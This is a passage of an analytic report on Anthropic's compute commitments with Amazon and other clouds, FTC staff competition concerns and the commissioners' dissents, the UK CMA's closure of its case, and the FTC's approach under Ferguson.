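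Some of Anthropic's other commitments are less firm. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reported total purchase and lease obligations of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. About $213.8 billion of this was for arrangements that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions not yet met. That amount does not appear to include the AWS minimum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of the end of September.

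Committing early has helped Anthropic so far. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later. Revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already reserved. Buying capacity at short notice can be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A long contract with Amazon is partly insurance against having to buy capacity this way.

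Anthropic's third-quarter computing and infrastructure costs were $9.86 billion, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate. Amazon's average minimum would take up 28% of that, and the three clouds' minimums together about 87%. If spending keeps growing quickly, Anthropic can offer the additional work to whichever supplier has the best price, but it will have little left to offer if spending stops growing.

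Amazon depends on this contract too. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the future spending that AWS had under contract from its customers at the end of September. AWS would not want to lose a customer this large when the contract ends, which gives Anthropic some leverage over prices and future chips. But Amazon can wait longer than Anthropic in negotiations because it has a guaranteed minimum from the contract.

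Anthropic has no comparable guarantee from its own customers. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, slightly less than its average annual minimum spending on AWS. If demand fell sharply, Anthropic would presumably cut the suppliers it could cancel first, and Amazon's share of its computing could rise without Anthropic choosing to rely on Amazon more.

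## Competition concerns, the commissioners' dissent and what regulators did

Anthropic's long contracts with Amazon mainly affect Anthropic. In Section 5 of their report, "Areas to Watch", FTC staff discussed two concerns that go beyond the cost of switching. A cloud provider that owns part of one AI developer might keep computing power or skilled people from others, and it might use what it learns from its partner to build competing models.

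### Computing power for other developers

A cloud provider normally rents its chips to whoever pays the most. If it also owns part of an AI developer, renting chips to that developer's rivals could reduce the value of its investment, so it might refuse them, charge them more or make them wait. The rivals would then train weaker models, or train them later, and lose some of their customers to the developer.

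Amazon's incentive to refuse to rent chips to Anthropic's rivals depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose AWS would earn $40 million in profit by renting chips to one of these rivals. Because Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's shares, refusing would pay only if it made Anthropic worth at least $274 million more, or about $170 million more if Amazon's unconverted notes are counted. Anthropic gains little if the rival rents from Google or Microsoft instead. But when chips are scarce, AWS can rent the same ones to another customer at the same price, so refusing the rival costs it almost nothing.

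AI chips were scarce in the period the FTC studied. In late 2023 AI developers reported waiting months to rent them from the major clouds. One cloud provider wrote internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", and that these customers were getting steep discounts and hoarding chips. In 2023 a provider wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips in short bursts and could not commit to long deals. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that almost everyone had more demand for AI than capacity to meet it.

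This is good evidence of a shortage, but not of a cloud provider withholding chips to help its partner. A provider that is short of chips has reason to prefer big customers with long contracts even if it owns no part of them. FTC staff wrote only that a provider "might consider limiting access", and they did not know whether service to start-ups had improved since 2023. To test the theory, an investigator would have to compare how a provider treated similar customers before and after it invested, and ask the start-ups it turned away whether they found chips elsewhere.

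Staff described a second way the partnerships could reduce the supply of computing power. If large AI developers are committed to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, other cloud providers lose the customers they need to expand, leaving everyone with fewer providers to rent from. Anthropic's recent deals with smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda suggest that its commitments have not shut them out.

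### Engineers

Staff made a similar argument about talent but had less evidence for it. One company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model, and staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate these people in a handful of firms. Their most concrete examples came from other deals. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of the AI start-up Inflection, Amazon hired Adept's and Google hired Character.AI's.

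In each of those cases the start-up lost its leader to the larger company. Anthropic kept its founders and got more money to hire with, so if anything the partnership made it a stronger competitor for engineers. The hiring deals remain controversial. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about "reverse acqui-hiring", in which a large company hires a start-up's best people and licenses its technology without buying the business.

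### What a cloud provider learns

Anthropic has to share a lot of information with Amazon. Amazon's chip designers need to know what slows Claude down, and its data-centre planners need to know how much capacity Anthropic will want. But Amazon also develops its own AI models. If this information reached the people building them, they could copy a training method that Anthropic had paid to develop, or aim a new model at Anthropic's most profitable customers.

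FTC staff found that cloud providers received the following kinds of information or access. The staff did not name the provider in any of the findings.

| What the provider had | How widely staff found it | How it could help the provider compete |
|---|---|---|
| Some core technology, such as models, training methods or source code | Multiple partnerships | Develop better models sooner |
| Engineers exchanged with the AI developer | At least one partnership | Learn methods that are hard to write down |
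| Customer counts and weekly revenue trends | At least one provider | See which products are selling |
| The partner's model outputs | At least one provider | Train its own models on them |
| Usage of its own models and outside models on its cloud | At least one provider | Decide which models to build |

The exchanged engineers could spend most of their time with the partner company. One company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology and intellectual property. The provider that planned to train on its partner's outputs expected those outputs to "accelerate our development efforts". In at least one partnership, the contract required the developer to share financial and performance information, which one company described as "very sensitive".

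Some providers also wanted to learn from their partners to compete. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. According to another internal document, waiting for in-house models to mature would leave the provider behind, and a partner could teach it the "art" of refining such models. One company that answered the FTC's order described the risk that cloud providers would "clone" their partners' research.

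Executives at one provider agreed that it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. Not building their own models could also harm competition, because customers would have one fewer company building them, but it is almost the opposite of copying a partner. Amazon kept building its own models and announced a new series called Nova in December 2024, while Claude was on sale through Bedrock. Amazon therefore competes with Anthropic and has a motive to use Anthropic's information, though this is no evidence that it did so.

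Reporting suggests that Amazon had less access to Anthropic's models than Microsoft had to OpenAI's. A week after the FTC sent its orders, The Information reported that Microsoft had the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, and so could recreate much of OpenAI's software. Two people familiar with Anthropic's agreements told the publication that Amazon and Google did not get Claude's weights. Amazon has to run Claude on its own machines to offer it through Bedrock, so the sources presumably meant that Amazon could not take the weights and use them as it liked.

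Their account is compatible with the staff's finding on core technology. Two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so at least one of its investors had some access to core technology. But that investor could have been Google, and the access could have covered training methods and not the model weights.

Usage data from Bedrock is a separate problem, because Amazon would have it even if it had never invested in Anthropic. Amazon bills Bedrock's customers, so it can see how much they use each model, including models from developers in which it has no stake. Making Amazon sell its shares would not change this. The partnership matters more for data on sales that Amazon does not handle, such as those through Anthropic's own API or a rival's cloud.

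In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff listed several questions for future work, including how cloud providers share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams, and how they might steer customers towards their own models. The first question leaves a serious gap in the argument, because staff knew that sensitive information had reached at least one cloud provider but had not established how far it spread inside the company. A finding of harm would need records of who saw the information and what they did with it, and some evidence that an independent cloud provider could not have learned the same things. It would also have to take into account the benefits, such as faster chips and the technical support that AI developers received.

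### Khan, Ferguson and Holyoak

In the FTC's press release on the report, Khan said that big technology companies' partnerships "can create lock-in", leave start-ups without essential resources and expose sensitive information. Staff had seen start-ups go without chips and had suggested why partnerships might make this worse, so "can" is accurate. But a reader could easily misread her as saying that staff had seen partnerships deprive start-ups of chips.

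The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from Section 5. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to understand how the partnerships worked, and that the companies' documents had added valuable insights. He objected to staff speculating about the future after a study that took less than a year and covered three partnerships among five companies. He accepted that speed may have been appropriate in a fast-moving industry, but he thought a quick, narrow study could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves. He told readers to skip Section 5 or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

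Ferguson wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC had to prevent them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers. He was equally worried that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

He could cite in support the staff's own statement that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. The two sides disagreed about whether the FTC should publish possible harms before testing them, but neither claimed that the study had proved harm. There is a reasonable case for publishing first, since regulators and companies can then look for the missing evidence while the contracts are still new. But people may repeat a possibility as a finding, especially when it comes from a law-enforcement agency.

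Ferguson's advice to skip Section 5 goes too far. The section contains several of the internal documents on chip shortages and on learning from partners, the kind of evidence he praised elsewhere. A reader can use those documents without accepting the staff's suggestions about possible consequences.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections and also asked whether agreements between cloud providers and AI developers might contain terms or design requirements that would restrict free speech in consumer products. She argued that some cloud companies had already censored certain viewpoints, and that some companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. The FTC had not asked about speech in its order, so the study contained little about it. Holyoak said the question "may be of future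 interest", which makes it similar to the areas to watch that she did not want in the report.

Critics outside the agency were harsher. In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, Steidler called the report a "nothing-burger" with no disturbing findings. He argued that competition in AI was healthy, citing $178 billion of venture funding in 2024 and Google's drive to get 500 million people using its Gemini chatbot.

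Steidler was right that staff had not shown any harm. But they had not tried to determine whether anyone broke the law, so the lack of such a finding does not show that the companies complied with it. His examples also do not address the concern about access to chips. Google runs its own cloud, so its success with Gemini is little evidence of how a start-up that has to rent computing power would fare. He describes the $178 billion as going to US companies in general, not just those developing AI.

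Neither Amazon nor Anthropic appears to have responded publicly to the staff report. Four months earlier, when Britain's competition authority ended its inquiry into the partnership, an Amazon spokesperson said the investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to Computing's *CMA clears Amazon's £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*. Anthropic did become a major competitor to OpenAI and Google, which gives the claim some support but does not address the concern that smaller developers could have lost access to chips while Anthropic grew.

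### Why Britain closed its case

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sent Amazon questions in April 2024 and closed the case on 27 September. To open a full merger investigation, the CMA had to believe that the two companies might no longer be distinct businesses. Under British law, "material influence" over a company's policy can be enough for this, even without a takeover. The CMA also needed either Anthropic's annual UK turnover to exceed £70 million or the two companies together to account for at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service.

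According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the deal failed both size tests, so the CMA had no jurisdiction. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic or whether the partnership harmed competition. ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* gave the correct reason, but "clearance" in the headline suggests more approval than the CMA gave. The CMA also decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

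The CMA's Amazon decision is still useful because it named the companies, which FTC staff had not done. Amazon had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise its concerns about them with Anthropic. The CMA blacked out some other rights. It also found that the cloud, Bedrock and model-licensing arrangements were all non-exclusive.

Amazon consistently told the CMA that it had not acquired material influence. The CMA replied only in general terms, saying that consultation rights could contribute to such influence, as could a computing contract that made a developer dependent on its supplier.

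Anthropic has since grown past the turnover test. Its worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and if just 1% of that came from Britain, its British turnover for those six months would be well over £70 million. A review of a later investment would be much less likely to end for the same reason, though this growth doesn't reopen the 2024 decision.

### The FTC under Ferguson

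President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC within days of the report's publication. By April 2025 Khan had left, Trump had fired the two remaining Democrats, and all three sitting commissioners were Republicans.

Lawyers disagreed about what this meant for the partnerships. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), written in the week after the FTC published its report, predicted closer scrutiny because both Trump and the Republican commissioners had criticised the power of big technology companies. Later that year, Weber and Levesque's *Cloud service-AI partnerships* said the FTC was unlikely to act against the partnerships if doing so could slow AI development. By then Trump had replaced Biden's order on AI, which encouraged the FTC to protect competition, with one that stressed American leadership.

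Weber and Levesque made an exception for cloud providers that used their dominance to stifle innovation or keep developers from the inputs they needed. That is essentially the staff's concern about access to chips, so even on this reading the FTC had not ruled that concern out. Weber and Levesque also reported a mid-2025 speech in which Holyoak said competition among AI developers was strong but warned that high fixed costs might eventually leave only a few.

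So far, the forecast of restraint looks more accurate. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public step on the Amazon–Anthropic partnership since Ferguson became chair, even after Amazon agreed to a much larger investment in 2026. The agency does not announce every investigation, so it may be conducting one confidentially. The FTC's 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic, which CBS News reported in October, are part of a separate consumer-protection investigation that reportedly concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, not Amazon's investment.
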